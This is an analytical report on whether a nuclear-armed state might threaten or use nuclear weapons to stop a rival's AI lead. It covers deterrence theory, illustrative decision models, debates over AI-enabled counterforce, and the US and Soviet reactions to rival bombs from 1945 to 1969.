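# Nuclear escalation when a rival nears decisive AI advantage

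## How an AI race could become a nuclear crisis

A nuclear crisis over artificial intelligence would be a confrontation in which a nuclear-armed state threatened or used nuclear weapons to stop a rival from gaining overwhelming power through AI. No such crisis has happened. The idea combines an old observation, that states sometimes fight because they expect to be weaker later, with a newer forecast about AI. In that forecast, AI progresses from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, to superintelligence, which would far exceed them at nearly all. Some writers expect that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate every other. The United States and China are the front-runners in AI, and both have nuclear weapons. Russia has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals but no AI industry of comparable strength. In this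 report, the leading state is the one ahead in advanced AI, and the lagging state is the nuclear-armed rival that fears falling behind for good.

### What deterrence rests on

A state with nuclear weapons is hard to conquer even if it would lose a war. Its protection is second-strike capability, the ability to survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. The forces needed for this usually survive because some of them are in submarines or on trucks that an enemy cannot find. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the example of an all-out war with China, which the United States might eventually win but will not risk because it could lose a major city.

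Counterforce is an attack on an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. A state has a disarming capability if it can destroy, block or intercept so much of a rival's force that the threat of retaliation no longer deters it. Whether AI could provide this capability is doubtful and much disputed. Decisive strategic advantage is a broader concept, meaning a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on rivals and keep that position. Patell and Guest (2026) use nearly the same definition in *Demonstrating Restraint* and think it is far from clear that AI could deliver such a lead.

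A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. A pre-emptive attack responds to a belief that the enemy is about to strike, perhaps within hours. Bombing a data center to halt a superintelligence project would be preventive, although Katzke and Futerman call it pre-emptive. A crisis that begins with a preventive motive can also create a pre-emptive one. For example, the lagging state might disperse its missiles as a precaution, the leading state might mistake this for preparation to attack, and both would then have to think about who fires first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire even if the fear had no basis.

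### The chain that has to hold

For an AI race to end in nuclear threats or nuclear use, five things have to be true:

1. A rival's AI advances quickly.
2. The lagging state's leaders notice, and believe what they see.
3. They expect the advance to end their deterrent or their independence.
4. They see no peaceful remedy.
5. They judge nuclear threats or nuclear use to be less bad than waiting.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence brought military gains gradually, other states would start their own projects and keep rough parity. Only a sudden jump would give the first developer a decisive advantage. The most commonly proposed cause of such a jump is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, at an accelerating pace.

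Leaders might be slow to believe any of this. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. AI capabilities are also hard to measure. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but a model's abilities show up only in imprecise tests, and a laboratory may be keeping its best model secret. Two governments could study the same evidence and disagree about which of them is ahead.

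That uncertainty can lead to panic as easily as complacency. Patell and Guest stress that a perceived threat could be enough to raise the risk of preventive action, even if the technology could never do what the lagging state fears. The fact that private companies build the leading American systems does little to reduce this risk. Patell and Guest cite a study of Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

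The expectation in the third condition is demanding. In the American case, according to Patell and Guest, a rival would have to believe that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on track to get it, and that Washington would want to use it to threaten the rival's survival. A government might believe all three and still expect the advantage to be temporary, in which case it could be sensible to wait for it to end.

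The lagging state can respond peacefully by trying to catch up, steal the technology or negotiate a deal. Katzke and Futerman name the three situations in which a state could race for superintelligence without much risk of great-power war: its rivals do not grasp what superintelligence would mean, the project stays secret (probably impossible at the scale required), or its rivals believe they can still win. A government that thinks it is a few months behind will presumably buy more chips before it considers using nuclear weapons.

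Rendall and colleagues find it hard to picture China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over the training of an AI model, because training kills nobody and looks harmless. They still think a state might risk nuclear war to avoid a rival's decisive advantage, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think this would be most likely if the rival's AI were visibly in an intelligence explosion.

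These conditions are unlikely to all hold at once for most of a race. Early in the rival's project, there is plenty of room for diplomacy and little reason for alarm. Evidence strong enough to convince a sceptical head of government would probably arrive late, when the project was far along and little time was left to bargain. If the conditions ever do all hold, it may be for a short and very tense period near the end.

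### Losing the deterrent, or losing everything else

The third condition covers two fears. One is that AI will let the leading state disarm its rival by finding the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, building a working missile defence, or breaking into the rival's command system. The other is that the rival will keep a usable arsenal but lose its independence anyway. The leading state's economy might outgrow the rest of the world's, its software might be inside every foreign network, or it might use influence operations to decide who governs other countries. Patell and Guest include cyberattacks and foreign interference, along with new weapons, among the things powerful AI might enable.

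These fears create different pressures. A government that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to use its nuclear weapons, or threaten to, before they lose their value. A government that expects economic or political subjugation can count on keeping its missiles, but they are a poor means of preventing that outcome. No government would start a nuclear war over a lost export market or a suspicious election, and there may never be a single act grave enough to make the threat believable.

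Katzke and Futerman's case for war rests mainly on the first fear, because they think superintelligence would be decisive only if it undermined nuclear deterrents. That part of their argument is weaker if the deterrent would survive. But there would still be danger, because a state whose missiles still work may feel safer making threats if it expects those missiles to restrain the other side's response.

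### An illustrative calculation

A small calculation shows how the final judgement depends on the rest. Its numbers are all made up to illustrate the trade-off and are not estimates.

Suppose the lagging state's leaders value continued independence at 1, subjugation at 0 and general nuclear war at −2. Let x be the chance of subjugation if they wait. Acting means trying to stop the rival's project by force or by nuclear threats. It leads to general war with probability e. If it does not lead to war, it fails to stop the project with probability f, and the leaders then face the same chance of subjugation as before. Waiting is worth 1 − x. Acting pays when

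(1 − e)(1 − fx) − 2e > 1 − x

which rearranges to x > 3e / (1 − (1 − e)f).

If leaders see a one-in-ten chance of general war (e = 0.1) and a one-in-two chance of failure (f = 0.5), the threshold is about 0.55, so they should act only if they think subjugation is more likely than not. With f = 0.9, the threshold rises to about 1.58. No probability can be that high, so acting is worse than waiting even for leaders who are certain that waiting means subjugation, because an attack that usually fails leaves most of the old danger in place and adds the danger of war. The table gives the threshold for x at some other combinations of e and f.

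| Chance of general war (e) | Acting always works (f = 0) | Fails half the time (f = 0.5) | Fails nine times in ten (f = 0.9) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.29 | never |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | never |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | never | never |

A threshold of 0.55 is hard to reach. Patell and Guest ask three questions: whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the rival is on track for it, and whether the rival would use it to threaten the state's survival. Few governments are 80 percent sure of anything about superintelligence, but even a leader who was that sure of a yes to each question, given a yes to the earlier ones, would put the chance of all three at about 51 percent. That is below the threshold, so the leader would still wait.

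The speed of the race affects both x and f. Early on, an attack on a few buildings might set the project back for years, but x is low. As the rival approaches its goal, x climbs, and f may climb with it because the rival may have copied the model to many sites and spread its engineers' knowledge. Acting is worthwhile only if x gets high before f does, which may never happen. Leaders would have time to find out in a slow race, but a sudden jump would force them to guess.

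Many arguments that states will fight to prevent a rival's rise are weakest on how much an attack can achieve. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that a large shift of power doesn't fully explain war unless the theory also specifies how fighting would remove the cause. Destroying a data center removes some chips, but the rival still knows how to build the next one. If the attack delays the rival by six months, the leaders will face the same choice again with an angrier opponent.

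The calculation is biased toward waiting in one respect, because it assumes that waiting carries no risk of war. If waiting carried a 5 percent chance of general war, the threshold of 0.55 would fall to 0.30. The result depends just as much on the value of −2 assigned to general war. Leaders who rated it at −5 would never act at e = 0.1 and f = 0.5. Leaders who expected to die with their regime, and so thought subjugation as bad as war, would act once x passed 0.18. The model also treats sabotage, air strikes, nuclear threats and nuclear use as a single action, though each would have its own e and f.

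### Why a promise might not help

The calculation also leaves out bargaining. Because war is destructive, there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. The leading state could promise to respect its rival's independence and share the benefits of its AI.

Many theories of war hold that states fail to reach such settlements because one side misjudges the other's strength or resolve. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that a large, fast shift in power can cause war even between states that know everything relevant about each other. The declining state could secure a certain share of what is in dispute by fighting now, while it is still strong. To avoid war, the rising state has to offer at least that much, and part of what it offers has to come later. By then it will be stronger and will have no reason to accept less than it could win by force. It may sincerely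 intend to keep its promise, but it cannot bind itself to do so, and both sides know this in advance. If what it can hand over now and credibly promise for later adds up to less than the declining state could get by fighting, the declining state fights.

Powell gives the condition in a simple form. Let Δ be the rise in the rising state's chance of winning a war between now and later, and d the fraction of the disputed value that war would destroy. If the declining state cares enough about the future, it prefers to fight now when

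Δ(1 − d) > d

The left side is what it gains by fighting before the shift, and the right side is the value lost by fighting. If war would destroy a fifth of the value, the gain exceeds the loss when the shift is more than 25 percentage points.

In this formula, Δ cannot be larger than 1, so once war would destroy half of what is at stake, no shift in power is big enough to justify it. General nuclear war between the United States and China would surely destroy more than that. Taken at face value, Powell's model does not predict that a lagging state would deliberately start one. It does allow for smaller steps, such as sabotage, a blockade or a limited strike, whose expected losses are small enough for the shift in power to justify them, even though each carries some chance (e in the calculation above) of general war.

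Powell explains pre-emptive war by the same logic. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its opponent, which amounts to a sudden shift in power. Powell also covers disputes over sources of strength, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938, where one concession makes the next harder to refuse. A lagging state that agreed to stay behind in AI would be making this kind of concession.

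Better information would not necessarily calm such a dispute. According to Powell, Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Patell and Guest add that intentions change over time, that a new government may not share its predecessor's intentions, and that a rival may suspect overwhelming power would change whoever held it.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why the rising state does not limit its own future strength, as states have done by creating demilitarized zones or abandoning weapons programmes. A limit on AI would have to cover software that is easy to copy and improves fast, so inspectors would find it much harder to check than a demilitarized zone.

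In December 2026 the United States leads China in AI by roughly four to nine months, depending on who measures and how. The research group Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models (those anyone can download, the strongest of them Chinese) had trailed the frontier by four months on average since January. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported a gap of up to nine months in late November. The American lead in computing power is much wider, about nine to one according to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), and it will matter more as AI does more of the research.

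## Could AI disarm a nuclear-armed state?

A state with a lead of a few months in AI would have to turn it into a disarming capability before it could threaten a rival's missiles. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubted that AI would make any of the possible routes reliable. The debate is about submarines, mobile launchers, missile defence and command systems. Missile silos get little attention because they don't move, so an attacker with accurate warheads already knows where to aim.

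### Why AI might make it affordable

By 2025, the idea that AI could overturn nuclear deterrence was common in policy writing. The political scientist James Fearon, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), cites Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) as an example of the claim that AGI could matter as much as the nuclear revolution. Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) turns the claim into an argument about costs.

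According to Pimpale, disarming a nuclear power has always been physically possible but far too expensive. The relevant measure is the cost-exchange ratio, or how much one side must spend to cancel each weapon the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the side building missiles. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s, even without better robots, AI could do most of the design, integration and paperwork in military engineering. The leading state's costs might then fall by a factor of ten while its rival's stayed the same.

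The evidence comes partly from the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and sales and administration another 21 to 22 percent. If AI did all of that work for free, the remaining costs would still be 31 to 51 percent of the original, a saving of a factor of two or three. To achieve a tenfold saving, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of building and launching the hardware. Pimpale's partial answer is that many parts are expensive only because manufacturers make so few of them. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical components may cost a few thousand.

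A tenfold fall would not reverse the ratio in the missile example either, because it would bring the interceptor's cost down to $1 million, the same as the missile's. In Pimpale's illustration of a reversed ratio, interceptors cost $100,000, a hundredfold fall.

In a longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a state with a big enough AI lead would need two to five years to build the necessary forces, and that only the United States and China could plausibly try. Even two years is more than twice the largest estimate of the current American lead over China. The plan therefore depends on that lead growing, which Pimpale thinks could happen once AI systems contribute heavily to their own development.

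### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy. Seawater blocks radar and nearly all other electromagnetic signals, so navies search for submarines mostly by listening. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other underwater. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean.

AI might help find submarines by combining many weak signals. Winter-Levy describes a system that would merge data from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar. The magnetic sensors detect a steel hull's effect on the local magnetic field, and the radar might pick up the faint wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Pimpale also describes satellites that fire pulses of light into the water and could detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Both kinds of satellite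 would give only occasional sightings, so the attacker would need underwater drones to follow a submarine between them.

The drones are the weak point of this scheme. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that a small vehicle can carry only limited power and equipment, and that communicating underwater is difficult. A drone that finds a submarine also has to report it without revealing itself. Finding even British and Chinese submarines, which pass through known narrow waters to reach the open sea, would require so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve a lot along with AI.

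The defender can make its submarines harder to find at modest cost. It can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jam the sensors, or keep its boats near home, where its own forces can chase drones away. Fearon relays a suggestion that nuclear powers could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no foreign navy could reach them.

Still, submarines have not always been safe. Winter-Levy notes that from the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. The United States never came close to being able to disarm it, but the case shows that a nuclear power can fall behind for years in keeping its submarines hidden.

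### Tracking mobile launchers

China and Russia also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. The American government probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and AI is good at sorting through such data. Militaries parade these trucks in public, so there are plenty of pictures to train it on. According to Winter-Levy, in most unclassified modelling the attacker covers the area around a suspected launcher with nuclear warheads. If the search area were smaller, the attacker would need fewer warheads, which are in limited supply.

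A truck's position is useful only while the truck stays there. Horowitz stresses that the attacker must pass the location to a weapon, which must then travel to the target. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 310 square kilometres after ten minutes, and within about 2,800 after half an hour (less in practice, since it will probably keep to roads). The attacker would have to hit every launcher before it moved away, and do so at nearly the same moment.

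Many countermeasures need no advanced technology. Lalwani mentions netting over roads, dummy trucks, and short moves at night or under cloud. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down satellites. Fearon adds that better prediction cannot overcome real randomness. If a commander privately flips a coin to choose a route, no AI system can predict the choice.

Pimpale argues that a surprise attack would avoid many of these obstacles. In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison and most of their submarines and bombers at known bases. The attacker would still have two hard tasks: finding the few submarines at sea and hitting everything else before the victim could respond. Missiles launched from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a reply.

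A state that had spent years worrying about its rival's AI would be hard to surprise. It could keep some of its missile trucks on the road every day, though this would mean higher costs, more accidents, and nuclear weapons moving around the countryside in peacetime.

### Missile defence

A defence against intercontinental missiles has to detect the launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at about twenty times the speed of sound, separate warheads from decoys and hit them, all in less than thirty minutes. The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, and Pimpale puts the accuracy of each at 55 percent.

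AI could improve tracking and perhaps help engineers design lighter, cheaper interceptors. In the longer version, Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The number has to be so large partly because satellites in low orbit cannot hover over a target, so only a small fraction of them would be within reach of any particular launch.

A state can counter missile defences by launching more missiles, surrounding the warheads with cheap decoys, using weapons that change direction in flight, or attacking the interceptors. It knows that its rivals watch its missile tests, so it can also corrupt the data that the defence learns from. Winter-Levy says most experts still think the technology favours the side firing the missiles. Even if a missile shield became perfect, the state could deliver nuclear weapons by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would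 travel thousands of miles on its own. Fearon asks why a country that cannot keep out smuggled drugs should expect to keep out small nuclear devices.

Pimpale's case doesn't require a perfect missile defence, though, because one that would fail against a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike. The number left is therefore critical, and the arithmetic is below.

### Breaking into command and communications

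An attacker might block the order to fire nuclear weapons rather than attack the weapons themselves. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to affect nuclear command, and the hardest to assess from outside. AI systems are already good at finding flaws in software. An intrusion could blind the early-warning network or delay a message, giving the attacker time to destroy forces it would otherwise have missed.

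The American nuclear command system consists of more than 150 separate systems, with several ways of sending the same order. Some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. Intruders also struggle to predict whether a cyberattack will work. They cannot test it on the real network, because a test could look like the start of a war, and the accuracy of a simulation depends on how much they know about a very secret system. If they stay inside the network to learn more, they risk discovery.

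Fearon recommends keeping nuclear systems completely isolated from outside networks and using printed tables of random codes alongside encryption. He also expects any disruption to be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it quickly with physical destruction. Some states have arranged to retaliate even if their government is gone. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order a response, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead.

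The two camps disagree less about this route than they first appear to. Pimpale thinks outright control of a rival's warning system is unlikely, and expects AI to confuse operators, slow them down and make them doubt their screens. Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, but considers this fanciful. He objects that assuming AI may have any ability the laws of physics permit makes the possible threats endless and impossible to plan for.

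### The arithmetic of survivors

Even a very capable attacker could leave the other state with enough weapons to retaliate. Suppose the lagging state has six submarines at sea and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of sinking all six is 0.95⁶, or about 74 percent. There is then about a 26 percent chance that at least one survives, and a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads.

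Suppose the state also has 200 mobile launchers, each with a 99 percent chance of being destroyed. On average, two survive. The chance that none survives is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent, and the chance of destroying every submarine and every launcher is about 10 percent. These probabilities are made up, and they favor the attacker.

The attacker would need a success rate of about 99.995 percent against each target to have a 99 percent chance of destroying all 206. Demonstrating that rate with ordinary statistical confidence would take about 60,000 realistic trials without a failure. No one can run even one realistic trial of an attack on another country's entire nuclear force. Fearon and Winter-Levy both put great weight on this inability to test, and it seems to be the strongest point against a disarming strike. Better AI could raise the true success rate substantially without giving a president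 much reason to trust estimates of it.

Missile defence changes the result if few weapons survive. Two surviving launchers with one missile each would face 44 interceptors, and even a mediocre defence might stop both missiles. But if a submarine with 100 warheads survived, 56 warheads would get through even if every interceptor hit one.

All of this assumes that each weapon survives or is destroyed independently of the others. That assumption fails if the weapons depend on the same command system, because a single flaw could then affect them all, however many submarines and trucks the state has. Suppose the attacker has found a flaw that might disable the whole system for long enough to destroy every weapon, and that the exploit has a 50 percent chance of working. If it works, nothing gets launched. If it fails, the attacker still has the earlier 10 percent chance of destroying everything.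 The chance of complete success is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.10, or about 55 percent, even though no sensor or missile has improved.

The attacker's systems can also share a flaw. If the attacker uses the same software to track every target, one good decoy design might fool that software everywhere. A 10 percent chance of such a failure would limit the attacker to a 90 percent chance of success even if its weapons never missed.

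| Assumption | All 6 submarines destroyed | All 200 launchers destroyed | Everything destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent outcomes | 74% | 13% | 10% |
| A command flaw the attacker can exploit half the time | 87% | 57% | 55% |
| A 10% chance that decoys fool all the tracking software | 66% | 12% | 9% |

A state can restore some independence by letting submarine crews fire without a new order, as Britain's letters of last resort may allow. This raises the risk that a crew fires by mistake.

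Theorists and American policymakers also disagree about how much a few surviving weapons matter. Most academic theorists hold that an attack which destroyed 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would still be pointless, because the remainder could devastate the United States. American policy has long been based on the opposing view, known as damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that a state able to reduce its losses can make more believable threats. If the second view is right, AI could strengthen the leading state's bargaining position long before that state came close to being able to disarm its rival.

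### How fast the defender can adapt

The sceptics' case depends on defenders having time to respond. Winter-Levy compares how fast the leading state turns AI progress into military advantage with how fast its rival adapts. If the leading state is faster, there may be periods when the rival's forces are unusually vulnerable.

A state that filled the ocean with sensors or orbit with interceptors would give its rivals years of warning. But they might not notice better software for analyzing data the state already collects, and that software might be what reveals their launchers. Even then, the state's armed forces would have to test it and rewrite their plans, and a leader would have to be willing to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on the software's output.

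Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues that combining so much sensor data may be computationally intractable, meaning that no computer could do it in the time available. Fearon largely agrees, while Winter-Levy is unsure about going that far. If the task is intractable, even a superintelligence could not carry out a disarming strike.

Horowitz is more cautious about the pace of progress. His article covers specific military uses of AI, not AGI, and he accepts that the danger to submarines and launchers would be greater if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts assume. To show how widely experts disagree, he cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher expected AI to be able to conduct mathematical research in about 45 years. AI systems were making mathematical discoveries by 2026. Batteries and sonar have not improved that quickly, but AI's progress in mathematics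 is a reason not to rely too heavily on expert timelines.

On present evidence, Fearon, Horowitz, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger technical argument. An attacker needs several difficult systems to work together the first time, while a defender can gain a lot of protection from decoys and nets. Pimpale's cost argument is weakest against these cheap measures. AI might make an interceptor cheaper than a missile, but tracking would have to become very cheap for an attacker to win a spending contest against a defender who builds dummy trucks. Pimpale is more persuasive about temporary vulnerability, particularly if a defender leaves its forces in garrison and its government is slow to notice what has changed.

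The defender's response is also dangerous. Trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and a state that fears intrusion may pass launch authority down to junior commanders or rely more on launch on warning. Horowitz expects states to take such risks with AI in their own nuclear systems mostly when they lack confidence in their second-strike forces. Fearon thinks a calculated first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

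### A discovery that rivals cannot inspect

An announcement on 5 December 2026 showed how difficult it can be to judge a rival's new capability. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also brought forward their plans to switch their own systems to "post-quantum" encryption to the first half of 2027.

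The companies did not claim to have broken all encryption. They said the weaknesses do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. CyberScoop (2026) interpreted the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is near. The companies did not name the affected algorithms or explain how practical an attack would be, and their statement does not mention military or nuclear systems.

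Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed part of this two days earlier. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use. Whitehouse said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which would remain "the domain of national security". He declined to identify the algorithms or to say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

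Outsiders can often check a cryptographic result. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that a full attack of that kind is easy to check, because anyone can run the code on a weakened version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. Chinese and Russian officials could not run such a check in December. They knew that the American government had learned of a real weakness in algorithms now in use. They could not tell how long it had known or whether any of their own military links were at risk, and an assurance about the public's safety does not answer either question.

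No published source connects the discovery to nuclear command, and a mathematical weakness would not affect printed tables of truly random codes that are used only once. A cautious general staff might still check every link in its command system and assume the system was compromised until it had finished. A breakthrough in software for finding submarines would create the same problem, but the leading state would have no reason to announce it.

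Like Patell and Guest, Karl Mueller warns in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that fear of such a capability could lead to a preventive attack even if the capability does not exist. An estimate of x, the chance of subjugation in the earlier calculation, pushes leaders toward acting equally whether or not it is correct. Soviet leaders in the 1980s feared a missile shield that the United States never built. A real capability may cause no crisis while it stays secret. A state whose forces are vulnerable needs better forces, while a state that is wrongly afraid needs evidence that its rival may be unable to supply without revealing how the rival's own systems work.

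## How nuclear powers reacted to a rival's first bombs, 1945 to 1969

Three times in the first 25 years of the nuclear age, a nuclear power faced the loss of its advantage as a rival acquired nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking the Soviet Union and later China to prevent this, and the Soviet Union at least hinted at attacking China in 1969. None of these attacks happened. The reasons are relevant to AI because a state falling behind in an AI race would face a similar choice.

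### The Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954

The American nuclear monopoly ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb about four years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely. The monopoly had been of limited military use. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949, a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not make the Soviet Union surrender.

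Some prominent Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union first. John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who advised the government on weapons, thought war was coming and favoured starting it early. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the Truman administration disowned him. Days later the Air Force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

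The Truman administration had already rejected preventive war in secret. *NSC 68* (1950), a National Security Council strategy paper for the president, warned that growing Soviet atomic forces could create a disastrous situation by 1954. It fairly presented the arguments of those who favoured war, who said that the Soviet Union was in effect at war already and that the West would never mobilise properly without the shock of open war. The paper called the second point "a powerful argument in the light of history".

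NSC 68, a 1950 US policy paper, opposed a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. It argued that the United States could attack only with atomic bombs, which would not force the Soviet government to give in, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also warned that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" at home, that many people in allied countries would doubt the war was just, and that a decent peace would be harder to build afterwards. But the paper kept the option of a pre-emptive attack, meaning a strike made when a Soviet attack was about to begin.

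The United States built up its military instead of going to war. Truman signed NSC 68 in September 1950, after the Korean War had begun. According to Teaching American History's introduction to the document, the military's budget request rose from less than $13 billion in the spring of 1950 to more than $60 billion in 1951.

President Eisenhower privately reopened the question of whether to start a war with the Soviet Union. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device, and on 8 September Eisenhower wrote to John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, about the cost of staying ready year after year for a sudden, devastating attack. If that cost threatened to drive the country into war or dictatorship, he wrote, its leaders would have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start the war at the best available moment. The following spring a study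 group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, proposed that the United States consider deliberately provoking war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a serious threat.

Eisenhower rejected preventive war. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and ruin from the Elbe to Vladivostok. In August he told reporters that preventive war was ridiculous and unthinkable, according to the newspaper report *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War* (1954). By the end of the year his administration's basic security policy ruled out both preventive war and any act meant to provoke war.

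### The Chinese bomb, 1963 and 1964

President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the "most significant and worst event of the 1960s", according to an adviser's recollection cited by Burr and Richelson (2000) in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. In January 1963, three months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be intolerable. Intelligence analysts were less alarmed, expecting China to become more assertive but not to take much greater military risks.

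In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed the options, which included sabotage, a blockade, an invasion by Nationalist forces from Taiwan, conventional air strikes, and a tactical nuclear strike on a Chinese target. General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memo, called overt force unrealistic. In December the chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing and then suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites, probably because the conventional plan needed so many sorties. Burr and Richelson believe nobody took up the suggestion.

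Kennedy also hoped for help from Moscow. In July 1963 he sent the diplomat Averell Harriman there to negotiate a nuclear test ban, with instructions to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wouldn't discuss it. He said that a nuclear China would be more restrained, because the countries without the bomb shouted the loudest. That September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether China would shoot down the planes carrying the 300 to 500 men.

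No civilian official had analysed a strike in detail until Robert Johnson, a State Department policy planner, did so in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964). He concluded that an attack would delay China's nuclear programme by four or five years at best, after which the United States might have to attack again under worse conditions. An attack might also miss undiscovered sites. Above all, he thought a Chinese bomb mattered too little to justify high military risks or serious political harm, since the United States could do far more damage to China than China could do in return.

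He was right to distrust the target list. American analysts believed that China's first bomb would use plutonium from a reactor at Baotou, but Baotou had no such reactor. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson described as incomplete but which had been producing since January 1964. China tested the bomb on 16 October, although the CIA had predicted on 26 August that it would not test before the end of the year.

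President Johnson's senior advisers had agreed a month earlier, on 15 September, that a Chinese test was preferable to an unprovoked American attack, though they kept the option of bombing the sites if war broke out for other reasons. *Memorandum for the Record* (McCone, 1964), the CIA director's account of a lunch that day, shows that some of them were resigned to the test. Secretary of State Dean Rusk said that knowing its exact date would not matter to him, because it was inevitable and he could think of no political action he would take. Ten days later, Bundy approached the Soviet ambassador once more, without success.

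### The Soviet Union and China in 1969

The Soviet Union's crisis with China began on 2 March 1969, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River. Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, argues that Mao Zedong meant the attack as a warning to deter Soviet aggression. Soviet leaders instead concluded that if China would attack while it was so much weaker, they could not tell what it might do later.

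Soviet leaders wanted border talks with China and hinted at nuclear attack to get them. Soviet radio told Chinese listeners about rockets that could carry nuclear warheads, and Moscow then denied making any threat. In June Soviet bombers moved to Siberia and Mongolia and practised strikes on Chinese nuclear sites. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed those sites. Moscow asked foreign communist parties similar questions.

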